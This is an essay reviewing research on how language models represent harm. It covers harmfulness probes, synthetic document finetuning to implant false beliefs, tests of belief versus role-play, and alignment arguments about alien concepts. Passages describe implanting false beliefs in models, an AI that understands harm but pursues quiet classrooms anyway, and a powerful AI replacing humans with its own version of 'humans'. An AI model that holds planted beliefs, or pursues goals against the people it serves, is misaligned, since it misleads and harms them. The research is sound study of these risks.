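The harmful and harmless requests in these experiments often come from different datasets, which differ in more than harmfulness. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that the requests in one popular harmful dataset all end with a full stop, while those in a popular harmless one usually don't. A classifier that used only punctuation could separate the two datasets almost perfectly.

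In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets they had been trained on, but they classified most requests from unfamiliar datasets as harmless. They correctly classified 0% to 43% of the requests in two unfamiliar harmful datasets, depending on the model and the training data, and 79% to 95% of those in an unfamiliar harmless dataset.

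A simple program that counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar datasets, nearly as good as the probes. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful requests while keeping their structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests are typically phrased. They also responded to alarming words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

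The replacement test may exaggerate the problem, because some of the new requests were odd. GPT-4o had to choose words that resembled the originals, and its instructions included "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money". Rephrasing may have helped partly by turning strange sentences into normal ones.

The probes failed even though three of the models could recognise harmful requests themselves. When Wang and colleagues asked them to classify requests, these models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The probes had learned an easier way to sort the training examples.

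Llorente-Saguer had more success after removing the final punctuation. Directions from just two datasets ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 98% of the time on average, in a test that included three unfamiliar datasets. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues counted how many requests fell on the right side of a fixed threshold. If every score drops on unfamiliar data, a probe can miss nearly all the harmful requests and still rank them above the harmless ones.

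But a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests well doesn't necessarily track harmfulness itself. Llorente-Saguer compared a direction based on all the tokens of the request with one based on the last of the added tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found a representation of refusal. The two directions were 73° apart, yet both separated the requests well.

The problem also affects how we should read the results of Cao and colleagues. A probe that relied on wording might easily keep working after further training, because that training changes the model but not the wording of the test requests. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern with pairs of requests matched for length and with requests from unfamiliar sources, though the probe was weaker on the unfamiliar requests from the start.

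In an exploratory forum report, *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi followed the model OLMo 3 through its training. Near the start, before the model had learned anything, a harmfulness direction already separated the usual datasets very well, so it must have been relying on superficial differences. On Wang and colleagues' pairs of harmful requests and harmless replacements, the direction began near chance and improved with training. Directions from the earliest stages also failed to steer the finished model reliably, while later ones worked. Other researchers would need to confirm these results, but they suggest that comparing a trained model with an untrained one is an easy way to find out how much of a probe's success is unrelated to what the model understands.

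### What would connect a direction to the concept of harm

If a direction is related to the concept of harm, it should track harm even when harm occurs without the things that usually accompany it, or when those things occur without harm. The table lists some possible cases. "High" and "low" describe how strongly the direction is active while the model processes each one.

| Case | If the direction tracks harm | If it tracks something else |
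|---|---|---|
| Someone asks how to kill a Python process | Low | High, if it tracks violent words |
| Someone cycles the wrong way down an empty one-way street | Low | High, if it tracks lawbreaking |
| A manager lawfully ruins an employee's reputation | High | Low, if it tracks lawbreaking or injury |
| A pupil describes being mocked for months and asks for advice | High | Low, if it tracks requests the model should refuse |

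The direction's activation should also depend on the facts that determine whether something is harmful. If it increased when a story from the stipulation test included a lost job or lost friends, but not when the same loss had a different cause, the model would seem to be taking the right considerations into account.

Steering experiments could test whether a model's judgment that something is harmful also affects the conclusions people draw from harm, such as that the victim deserves an apology or compensation. If adding a direction to the model's activations changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly" but affected none of these conclusions, the direction would represent a label more than the concept. A direction that represents the concept should also not change answers to questions unrelated to harm, such as whether the event happened indoors.

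*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives a reason to study a model's moral judgements separately from its refusals. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of OLMo 3's activity from one request to a closely matched one and measured how much the model's refusals and moral judgements changed. Copying a larger share of the activity that carries moral information changed the moral judgements more, but the effect on refusals levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. A direction that explains when OLMo 3 refuses may therefore leave out much of what the model uses to judge right and wrong. This may not be true of other models, since Llama's refusals seemed to draw on broader moral information. The main experiment also used only 42 pairs of requests.

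Internal evidence can show that a model has a stable way of sorting harms and uses the results in its reasoning. An externalist would also need to know where the model got the word "harm" before saying that it is thinking about harm in our sense. Two models with identical directions in their activations might have different concepts if people had used the word differently in their training texts.

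### One concept or several

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across kinds of risk than refusal directions do. This could mean that a model has separate concepts for violent harm, financial harm and so on, or that it has one concept of harm and several ways of recognising instances of it, as Millikan recognised her mother by smell and later by other means.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, weapons and employment scams. In all but one layer of Llama 3.1, a single direction captured at least 95% of the variation among the probes. This seems to be evidence for a single concept of harmfulness, but the 55 kinds also include tax planning, which is not usually harmful. The probes contrasted every kind with requests from the same general-purpose dataset,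 so the shared direction may partly reflect a difference from that dataset. A classifier that combined the probes was only 60% to 65% accurate on unfamiliar data.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, used better-matched examples. One harmful request asked for a plan to grow cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and its harmless partner asked the same about heirloom tomatoes. They calculated a general harm direction from all the categories together and a direction **v** for each of 11 categories. They then removed whatever a category shared with the general direction:

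remainder = **v** − (**v** · **g**)**g**

Here **g** is the general direction, scaled to length 1, and **v** · **g** measures how far **v** points along it. The remainder is perpendicular to **g**, so if it contained only the category's topic, adding it should not make a harmless request seem harmful.

When the models were asked whether a request could cause harm, the remainders for hate and adult content often changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while those for several other categories had little effect. The categories' effects ranked in much the same order in all three models. Harm judgments and refusals again responded differently. In Qwen 2.5, the remainder for hate raised "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of harmless requests.

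Most remainders also pushed the activity in later layers towards the general harm direction more than random directions did. We would expect this if the model had several ways of recognising harm that contributed to a single judgement. Two directions at right angles in one layer can belong to the same concept, just as the smell of someone's mother and the sound of her voice are different but both make them think of her.

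The categories may share something closer to "a request I should decline" than to harm, for two reasons. They include political campaigning and tailored financial advice, and one of the "harmful" requests is for a plan to put all one's savings into a single meme stock. Park and colleagues also kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one.

Some directions may have even less in common. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) compared directions for harmful content with directions for unsafe use of the kinds of software tools an AI agent might operate. The two were nearly perpendicular in most layers of both models it tested. A model might still apply one concept of harm to both harmful content and unsafe tool use, or it might classify unsafe tool use as a technical mistake without applying a concept of harm.

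Counting directions can't settle whether a model has one concept of harm or several, because the number depends on the layer and on how researchers group their examples. In OLMo 3, Pace and colleagues found that seven kinds of harm shared a component but remained distinct, and that privacy was furthest from the rest. But we would not say that a person has two concepts of harm because they recognise a broken leg by looking and a breach of privacy by thinking about who read the letter. We would count their concepts by whether they draw the same conclusions from both cases and would apply a general discovery about harm to both. Machery's criterion for counting a person's concepts is similar.

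Researchers could apply this to a model by steering it separately along its directions for violence and for privacy, then checking whether each makes the model more likely to output that the victim deserves compensation. They could also teach the model something new about harm using only examples of violence, then test whether its answers about a stolen diary reflect it.

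## Changing a model's beliefs and checking whether the concept survives

Researchers who test a finished model have to guess how it went wrong. They could instead cause the error themselves, by training one copy of a model to believe something false about humiliation and another to use the word "harm" differently, and then checking what else changed in each.

### Synthetic document finetuning

One way to implant a false belief in a model is synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on invented documents that take the belief for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false claims in the chat model Llama 3.3, mostly one at a time. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

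The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. The description includes supporting details and the claim's consequences, so that the documents don't contradict one another. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the documents would have to be consistent about whether the length of a year had changed.

A language model then lists kinds of document, such as textbooks and news articles, proposes specific documents of each kind, and writes and revises them. Slocum and colleagues produced about 40,000 documents for each claim, averaging about 500 tokens. Finally, they trained Llama to predict these documents, much as in pre-training. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short marker at the start of each invented document. Without these precautions, the model kept bringing up the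 claim in conversations that had little to do with it.

The documents also need to be varied. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but was much less likely to use the claim elsewhere. A model trained on paraphrases of a claim about humiliation might repeat the claim without using it to judge whether someone was harmed.

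### How deeply the beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues first tested whether models used the implanted claims in their reasoning. For instance, a model that believes bakers should use hotter ovens should expect the ovens to wear out sooner when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. The finetuned models generally passed such tests, except on the most absurd claims. Models that had only read the claim in a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) did too.

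The researchers challenged the models by telling them that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had read the claim in a prompt often gave it up, while finetuned models mostly kept it. Extra reasoning also made little difference. In a test of six claims, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B changed sides partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

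Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal representations of ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted claims. It usually classed the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. They then ran a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, into which they had implanted 20 true claims and 20 false ones. They trained probes to separate the true implanted claims from the false ones, and tested each probe on a claim it had not seen. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before.

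Models adopted plausible falsehoods most readily. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to a false answer accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how well the model adopted the belief. Llama readily adopted the belief that children dream in black and white until the age of three or four. The model that learned the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify the law as an error when asked to criticise a text.

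Some of these successes are less impressive than they look. The original model already treated many of the false recent events as plausible, because the true ones were surprising. The scoring also left out ambiguous answers, which may have made some beliefs look firmer than they were.

The claim that humiliation has no lasting effects is probably harder to implant than the one about dreams, since it conflicts with so much of what people write. A narrower claim, such as that the distress nearly always fades within a week, might work better. The belief that only bodily damage is harm is partly about values, and Slocum and colleagues did not test beliefs of that kind. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think it could be implanted, because invented documents about how a model should behave affected which values the model picked up from later training.

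### Beliefs placed in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for every belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a labelled slot in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim in the slot before each document. They tested it on claims it had never seen, including the claim that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas.

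A response counted as showing belief only if it acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the share of such responses rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. This test may be too strict, since a person who says "the sign says the road is closed" usually believes the road is closed.

Sutradhar and Roger compared this model with 25 others, each finetuned on a single claim. For most kinds of claim, it worked out consequences and made rough estimates nearly as well as the others. In practical tasks such as debugging code, it cited the prompt far more often. It was also more likely to give up the claim when a user asked if it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. Rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt narrowed some of these gaps, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that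 this could have taught it not to mention the prompt without strengthening its belief in the claim.

They therefore also translated the model's activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms appeared much more often than usual when the original model read a false claim. When the trained model read a false claim in the slot, the results were much like those for a true one. This is evidence that the trained model doesn't internally mark the claim as false while going along with it, though the test can only detect marking that shows up in such words.

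The single model would suit a pilot experiment on harm, because researchers could switch from a claim about humiliation to one about slander without retraining. The main experiment would need beliefs that hold up better under challenge, which favours finetuning a separate model on each claim. However, Sutradhar and Roger found that models finetuned on one claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the single model kept most of this ability.

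### Belief or role-play

A model could pass many of these tests by playing a character who believes the claim. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) encountered this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Testing a lie detector requires examples of a model saying something it disbelieves, and they had hoped to create some by implanting a known belief. They concluded that researchers can't assume the implanting worked, because checking whether the model holds the belief is as hard as finding out what any other model believes.

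Even with a prompt, it can be difficult to tell whether a model's belief has changed or the model is only playing a role. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini usually kept claiming to be Qwen after they told it that it could stop role-playing. The same remark almost always made it drop the characters assigned by the MASK honesty benchmark. They suspect that the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the benchmark's prompts only started a role-play.

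Direct questions are a poor way to tell whether a model believes a falsehood or is only pretending to. Lucassen (2025), in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, instructed Llama 3.3 to pretend to believe a falsehood about honey going off. The model scored 100% on four measures that earlier research had used to detect belief. Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend. It did well on direct questions but badly when asked to scrutinise its own reasoning.

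They then trained a model on conversations whose system prompt told it to pretend that a claim was true. Without the prompt, the model no longer acted on the claim. But in synthetic document finetuning, a warning at the top of each document that its contents were false made little difference, except for the most absurd claims. These results suggest that this finetuning does more than teach a model to pretend on request.

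The depth measures are less useful for ruling out a role that the model never leaves. In the stricter test, one feature that helped a probe find the implanted falsehoods was also active for hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some of the falsehoods a little like suppositions. But if a role governed everything a model did in connection with humiliation, it is hard to see how the role would fall short of a belief. Smith and colleagues count a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour, and by that standard a permanent role is a belief. Philosophers who think that a belief must also be a particular kind of internal state would want more evidence.

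Lucassen also tried to use models' harm-avoidance training to expose role-play. A model that was only pretending to believe that bleach is a good sports drink should stop pretending when a user is about to drink some. The results were not what Lucassen expected, and a commenter pointed out that the finetuned model seemed not to have learned the claim very well.

### Two models of harm

The experiment on harm would use copies of the same model, the first trained on documents in which humiliation has no lasting effects. School studies would report that mocked pupils were back to normal within days, and former employees would struggle to remember what their managers had said about them. None of the documents should state whether humiliation is harmful. If they did, researchers could not tell whether the model had inferred its answer from the belief or learned it directly from the documents.

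The second copy would train on documents that use "harm" only for bodily injury but are accurate about everything else. One document might report that a burglary left a family £3,000 poorer and afraid to sleep, but did them no harm. A third copy, trained on the same number of documents about an unrelated subject, would show which changes come from the finetuning itself. Training several copies of each kind on separately written documents would guard against one set having an odd effect.

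Researchers should first ask the original model about humiliations that have no lasting effects. On some accounts of harm, even an hour of misery is a harm. If the original model calls these humiliations harmful, coming to believe that humiliation never has lasting effects gives it no reason to change its answer. The questions would then have to be about lasting harm, or about how serious the harm was.

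After training, clear cases such as a broken leg and a stolen purse would show whether the change had spread beyond humiliation. Humiliation stories that state the lasting effects, as in the stipulation test, would come next. The first model should label these harmful, but its answers might reject the story. Slocum and colleagues' finetuned models often argued against contrary evidence, and this one might attribute the victim's job loss to something other than the humiliation. Researchers could ask the model what caused the loss and count only the answers that accept the story.

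A simple measure is

effect of stating the facts = (share judged harmful with lasting effects stated) − (share judged harmful without)

In an invented example, the original model might go from 85% to 95%, the first copy from 40% to 90%, and the second from 5% to 10%. The effect would be 10 percentage points for the original, 50 for the first copy and 5 for the second. The original's effect is small because its share was already high, and the second copy's is small because its share stayed low, so the shares matter as well as the effect.

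Researchers could use questions with related words to test how much of the old concept the second model still had. Ideally it would still call theft wrong, say that the victim was worse off, and recommend compensation. If it stopped recommending compensation, the training would have changed more than its use of a word. Researchers could also question both models in Spanish. Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs implanted in English carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so the first model should give the same answers in both languages. If the second model denied that theft is harmful in English but said that it is in Spanish, it would probably still have the ordinary concept of harm and have lost only the English word for it.

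Some spread to related words is reasonable, because a humiliation that nobody remembers calls for less compensation. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to look for this kind of spread, for example by testing whether a model trained on the discovery of a new planet in 2025 becomes more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026. Edits to a model's representations can spread similarly. In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) edited a model's representation of an object to add a feature, such as being used for chopping wood. The model then became more likely to attribute to the object other features that usually accompany the added one, while unrelated features hardly changed.

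For the internal comparison, researchers could use descriptions of harmful events to find a harmfulness direction in the original model, then apply it unchanged to the copies. If the direction stayed active when the second model read about a theft, that model would still be sorting events as before but using words differently. A truth probe would be less useful because it might class "theft harms nobody" as true whether the second model had a false belief about harm or used the word to mean bodily injury.

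| Test | Trained on the false belief | Trained on the narrower word |
|---|---|---|
| Did the theft of a purse harm its owner? | Yes | No |
| Did a humiliation harm the victim, if the story leaves out the effects? | Yes, but less often than before | No |
| Did it harm her, if it cost her friends and job? | Yes | No |
| Are humiliated people usually worse off a year later? | No | Yes |
| Does a theft victim deserve compensation? | Yes | Yes, if only the word has changed |
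| Is the harmfulness direction active for a theft? | Yes | Yes, if only the word has changed |

### What each view of concepts predicts

Burge and Sawyer would expect the first model to keep the concept of harm, since it is wrong only about humiliation. They would want to know which usage now determines what the second model means by "harm". If the documents describe a community that simply calls bodily injury "harm", the word may now express that community's concept. If the documents instead argue that everyone else is mistaken and only bodily damage is really harm, the model is more like the sofa theorist and may still have the ordinary concept. So two models could give the same answers in every row of the table but have different concepts because of what they had read. Correcting them might show which concept each one has.

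On Peacocke's view, if the possession condition for harm is a readiness to infer that someone was harmed from the fact that they were left worse off, the first model would still meet it and the second would not. The second would then have lost full mastery of the concept, even if it talked about theft as sensibly as before. On Segal's view, the two models' judgements about imaginary cases reveal their concepts, so the rows about theft and the lost job would matter most. Wikforss might say the second model still has the concept if most of its judgements about harm were still true.

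Holists would expect both kinds of training to affect the concept, with the models differing only in degree. Some evidence suggests that effects weaken with distance. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on liberal or conservative conversations changed their answers less as the questions moved further from the training topics, though it still affected results on a test of gender bias. But the other views allow for this too, because a changed belief also affects answers to related questions. A better test is whether the first model's answers about apology and compensation return to normal once a story states that the effects lasted. If they do, a changed belief explains the spread, but if some of the shift remains, the holist has a better case.

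Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that neither model has a concept of harm, and that the experiment compares two ways of changing the words a model produces. Their position would be harder to defend if the first model behaved as the table predicts in situations very different from those in its training documents, but the experiment could not refute it.

It may also be impossible to say exactly what the second model believes. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. Asked whether they believed it was on the bed or in a coat pocket, they might have no answer, and there may be no deeper fact about which they believed. Similarly, the second model might think that only bodily damage is harm, or it might use "harm" to mean bodily injury. If its reaction to every correction fits both interpretations, there may be no fact about which is right.

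### The nearest existing study

A limited search found no study that has run this experiment on harm. In the closest work, *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) gave models new definitions for 452 concepts, such as "publisher". Each new definition came from another concept, so a model might learn to define one kind of thing as a "very tall building". They then asked whether familiar examples still belonged to the category, such as whether Victoria University Press was a publisher.

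Ordinary finetuning brought Llama 2's definitions closer to the new version than the old for 366 of the concepts, but its judgements about examples showed a net change of less than 1%. ROME, a method that edits particular weights directly, changed about a third of these judgements. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) also found that models edited with ROME mostly kept the old examples in the category, and called this result unreasonable.

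Learning a new definition without changing how one applies the concept is unreasonable only if the definition determines what falls under the concept. Burge would not be surprised by it, because someone who learns a bad definition of "publisher" can still recognise publishers. The models may have kept their old concepts and acquired false beliefs about how to define them, or they may have only learned to recite a sentence. The study also used models that are small by current standards and did not test abstract concepts, so the results could be different for a concept like harm.

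Still, the result points to a risk in training the second model. If its training documents only defined harm as bodily injury, the model might recite the definition and still call theft harmful. The documents would also have to use the word in the narrower sense, calling broken legs harmful but not burglaries or slanders. Researchers would have to leave some kinds of case, such as fraud, out of the training to test whether the model extended the narrower use to them.

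## What the diagnosis changes for AI alignment

Suppose a school asks both models from the experiment on harm to suggest punishments that won't harm pupils. One model believes that humiliation has no lasting effects, while the other uses "harm" to mean bodily injury. Both suggest that pupils who talk in class should apologise on stage at assembly. A term later, the school shows both models records in which the pupils who apologised have missed weeks of lessons and dropped out of clubs.

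The model with the false belief now has a reason to stop recommending assembly, because the records contradict that belief. The model that means bodily injury can accept everything in the records and still recommend assembly, because it has followed the instruction perfectly as it understands it. More knowledge might even make matters worse, by helping it find other punishments that make pupils miserable without injuring them.

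The records might not persuade the first model either, since Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs can be hard to change. The school might fix the second model's error with one sentence telling it to avoid distress and loss as well as injury. But someone has to notice the problem first, and until then the model will keep reporting that nobody was harmed, which is true in its own sense of "harmed".

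### Whether a powerful system would have our concepts

The school can correct the narrow meaning because the model also understands "distress" and "loss". Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about systems that no choice of words could correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expresses this worry in *AGI Ruin*, writing that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use".

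The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, tries to find the one belief that would turn his outlook into Yudkowsky's. His best guess is that Yudkowsky expects powerful systems to use concepts that are alien to us, at least where it matters. In an extreme version, human concepts have no faithful translation into the system's internal terms. People could not give such a system their values, or even instructions it would reliably follow as intended. If it aimed to keep humans around, it would preserve its own version of "humans", and might replace us with something that fit that version and took fewer resources. The mismatch would become disastrous once the system was powerful enough to reshape the world.

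Wentworth illustrates this with an imaginary AI that models everything as quantum fields. It could pass an exam by simulating the examiner and finding which marks on the paper lead to a high grade. The simulation would contain humiliated pupils, but only as patterns in the fields, and the AI could predict what they do without using any concept of harm. Someone who wanted to tell it to avoid harm would have to describe harm in terms of fields.

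A commenter replied that such an AI could still predict how people would answer any question about what they meant. Another pointed out that this works only while people are there to answer. When nobody will check, the AI has to rely on its own idea of what people would have accepted, and that idea might match their judgements only in the situations they previously checked.

Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view roughly a 10–20% chance of being right. Yudkowsky sounds less extreme in the comments. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects bigger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own makeup, such as "easy to understand". Harm need not be one of these concepts. What harms people depends on what they feel and want, but an AI can treat those feelings and wants as facts about people. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, expects systems that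 predict human behaviour to represent human values for that reason, though he doesn't expect the systems to share them.

### Reasons to expect overlap

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give three reasons to expect minds to converge on similar concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings beforehand. Neural networks seem to contain many representations that people can interpret. And researchers can often combine parts of different networks successfully, which suggests the networks represent things similarly.

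These observations don't guarantee that any particular concept will carry over, so Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the observations by a hidden variable, and once you know its value, *X*₁ tells you nothing more about *X*₂. Alice can be sure of working out her variable from Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if

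*X*₁ alone determines her variable, and so does *X*₂ alone

The condition is sufficient because anything that both observations reveal must also be present in Bob's variable. It is necessary because Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his variable. A variable that meets all these requirements is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent, because you can measure it in any part of the container, and once you know it, the details of one part don't help you predict a distant part. Wentworth's *The Plan 2025 Update* adds that an alien or a superintelligence could not make much better predictions. Collisions between molecules quickly destroy any other information useful for prediction, except the volume and the number of molecules.

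Harm fits the theorem less neatly. Let *X*₁ be a humiliated pupil's diary and *X*₂ the school's attendance register. You might learn from either that he was harmed. But even if you already know this, a diary entry about hiding at home on Tuesday helps you predict the register, so harm alone does not explain the connection between them. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about harm here, though an AI might have the concept anyway. One commenter on the *Update* suspects concepts such as love and humour depend too much on the human mind to be natural for an AI.

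A translation alone would also be of limited use. The model that uses "harm" to mean bodily injury may still represent everything people mean by the word. The same commenter quotes Wentworth as giving roughly a 10% chance that ordinary training methods will be enough to align AI, even though Wentworth expects models to share human concepts.

### Understanding harm without caring about it

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks language models probably acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early. They learn from a vast amount of human writing and need these concepts to make sense of it. This is easier to accept if, as Butlin argued, a system can acquire our concepts through language.

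Carlsmith contrasts AI training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it could not make them care about genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. If a model already has the concept of harmlessness when developers start rewarding harmless behaviour, it is more likely to end up with motives that involve that concept.

The problem may instead lie in a model's goals. Carlsmith repeats an old warning about powerful AI, "the genie knows but doesn't care". A third model might agree that apologising on stage would harm the pupils but recommend it anyway because its goal is quiet classrooms. It shares our concept of humiliation and has no false belief about it, so neither evidence nor a clearer definition would help. It would be somewhat like the models that Zhao and colleagues trained to accept instructions they still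 registered as harmful.

Carlsmith also thinks it quite plausible that current models have strange motives. He is somewhat reassured that researchers find recognisable concepts inside models, but notes that this evidence is subject to selection, since researchers may overlook what they can't interpret.

### Concepts before values

Having AI systems learn what people care about from their behavior may not avoid these problems. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system will infer the wrong values if it ignores how people understand their situation.

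In their example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through a building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the shortcut will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The remedy is to infer her preferences and her understanding together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know about the shortcut. If she prefers the restaurant, she will go there in any case. If she prefers the bakery, she will go to the restaurant only if she doesn't know. After seeing her there, the observer should calculate

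P(prefers the bakery) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = ⅓

The observer who takes her knowledge for granted would put this at zero.

Rane and colleagues simulated this situation with simple mazes. When the simulated walker did not know about the shortcuts, it reached its preferred goal in only one maze out of three. A standard method for inferring preferences gave the wrong goal with high confidence, while a method that also accounted for what the walker understood gave the right one. A hundred people who watched the same routes made inferences much closer to those of the second method.

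Alice's mistake, though, is just a false belief. If someone told her the building was unlocked, she would go to the bakery. The experiment shows that an observer needs to know what people believe about their options, which is less than the paper's title suggests.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to a difference in concepts. Young children who watch someone pour juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one often say that there is now more juice. They have seen all the evidence, but on this account they lack the adult's concept of volume. A child and an adult could both want to share the juice equally and still disagree about which shares are equal. Likewise, a school and a model could agree that nobody should harm the pupils and still disagree about what counts as harm.

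Rane and colleagues conclude that we must align concepts before we can try to align values. That order seems too strict. Parents teach children to share long before the children understand volume, and arguments about fair shares may be part of how they learn about it. It is more plausible that agreement on values is unreliable until the concepts match well enough for the purpose.

### Concepts that no human has

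People at least already have the narrow concept of bodily injury. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that an AI's outputs could have contents that no human shares. They imagine asking a system why people in some community are dying younger. It searches medical records, weather reports and traffic data, and identifies a crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor may be real and useful for prediction even though no human word or phrase describes it.

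A system that speaks fluent English could still be using our words to express its own contents. Cappelen and Dever's earlier book adapted externalism to AI, but here they stress that externalism is true of human languages only because of how people happen to behave. People defer to experts and care about where a name came from. If they did neither, Burge's and Kripke's arguments would fail for their language. So we can't assume that a model's word "harm" means what ours does just because externalism is right about us.

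Cappelen and Dever apply this to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm. A system without the concepts of injury and harm could not follow that law as written. But developers could look for one of the system's own concepts that is suitably related to harm, such as one whose content depends on how well people's lives are going. Cappelen and Dever call this bridging. Alternatively, people could learn the system's concept by deferring to the system, though it is unclear whether human deference would work with an AI.

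They show that alien contents are possible, but not that such contents are likely. Their best example is a system built to find patterns that people have missed, whereas language models learn from human writing. They also say that we have to settle whether an AI's contents are alien before we can think about alignment. But bridging could work without an exact match, so we may not have to settle that first.

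When the difference is smaller, people can resolve it by discussing the interpretation. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) describes someone who asks an AI to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The AI adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bolder shapes and less text. The person and the AI need not disagree about any facts about five-year-olds. The paper proposes that the AI should show which features it is treating as relevant, so that the person can add, remove or reorder them.

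The school could ask its model what it looks for when deciding whether a punishment is harmful. If the model lists only wounds and illnesses, the school could add shame and lost friendships. It should then test the model on new cases, because Subramonyam and colleagues don't assume that such a list faithfully reflects what happens inside the model.

### Shared concepts and new cases

A model can share our concept of harm and still be badly wrong about what is harmful. An externalist might find all this less worrying, because a model that got the word "harm" from us in the right way is thinking about harm, so its judgement about assembly is simply mistaken. But knowing what the model is wrong about doesn't help the pupils on the stage.

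Even a small error can do a lot of damage if the model searches for the best option. Suppose there are 1,000 possible punishments, and the model correctly judges whether 990 of them are harmful. The other ten are humiliations that it wrongly considers harmless. If it chose at random, it would pick one of those ten 1% of the time. But if it chooses the most effective punishment that it considers harmless, and humiliation quietens classes best, it will pick one of them every time. The result is the same whether the model has a false belief about harm or uses "harm" to mean bodily injury.

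In a later essay, Carlsmith considers an AI guided by "schmonesty", a concept that mostly overlaps with honesty. He thinks the AI could still be honest enough in the cases that matter, particularly if it isn't trying to be as schmonest as possible, because maximising a concept tends to lead to odd cases. An AI also doesn't need subtle judgement to recognise the most obvious dangers, such as killing everyone.

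Carlsmith is more worried about manipulation. A very capable AI would have to decide which ways of influencing people count as manipulation, including methods that people can't understand well enough to judge. It could learn the concept from us, agree with us about every familiar case, and still apply it to those methods in a way that we would reject if we understood them. He observes that when two philosophers apply a concept differently after reflection, it isn't always clear whether they started with different concepts or extended the same one differently. So it may be hardest to tell a false belief from a different concept in the cases where people most need the AI to be right.

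New cases arise for harm too. Suppose pupils enjoy an AI tutor's company so much that they stop seeing their friends, and they say they have never been happier. Rival accounts of harm may disagree about whether the tutor has harmed them, and there is no established usage for the model to defer to. If the world determines what counts as harm, the model may be wrong in a way that nobody can yet demonstrate. If what counts as harm depends on how people use the word, the model's judgment may be neither right nor wrong until people decide whether the word covers such cases, and by then the tutor may have influenced their decision.

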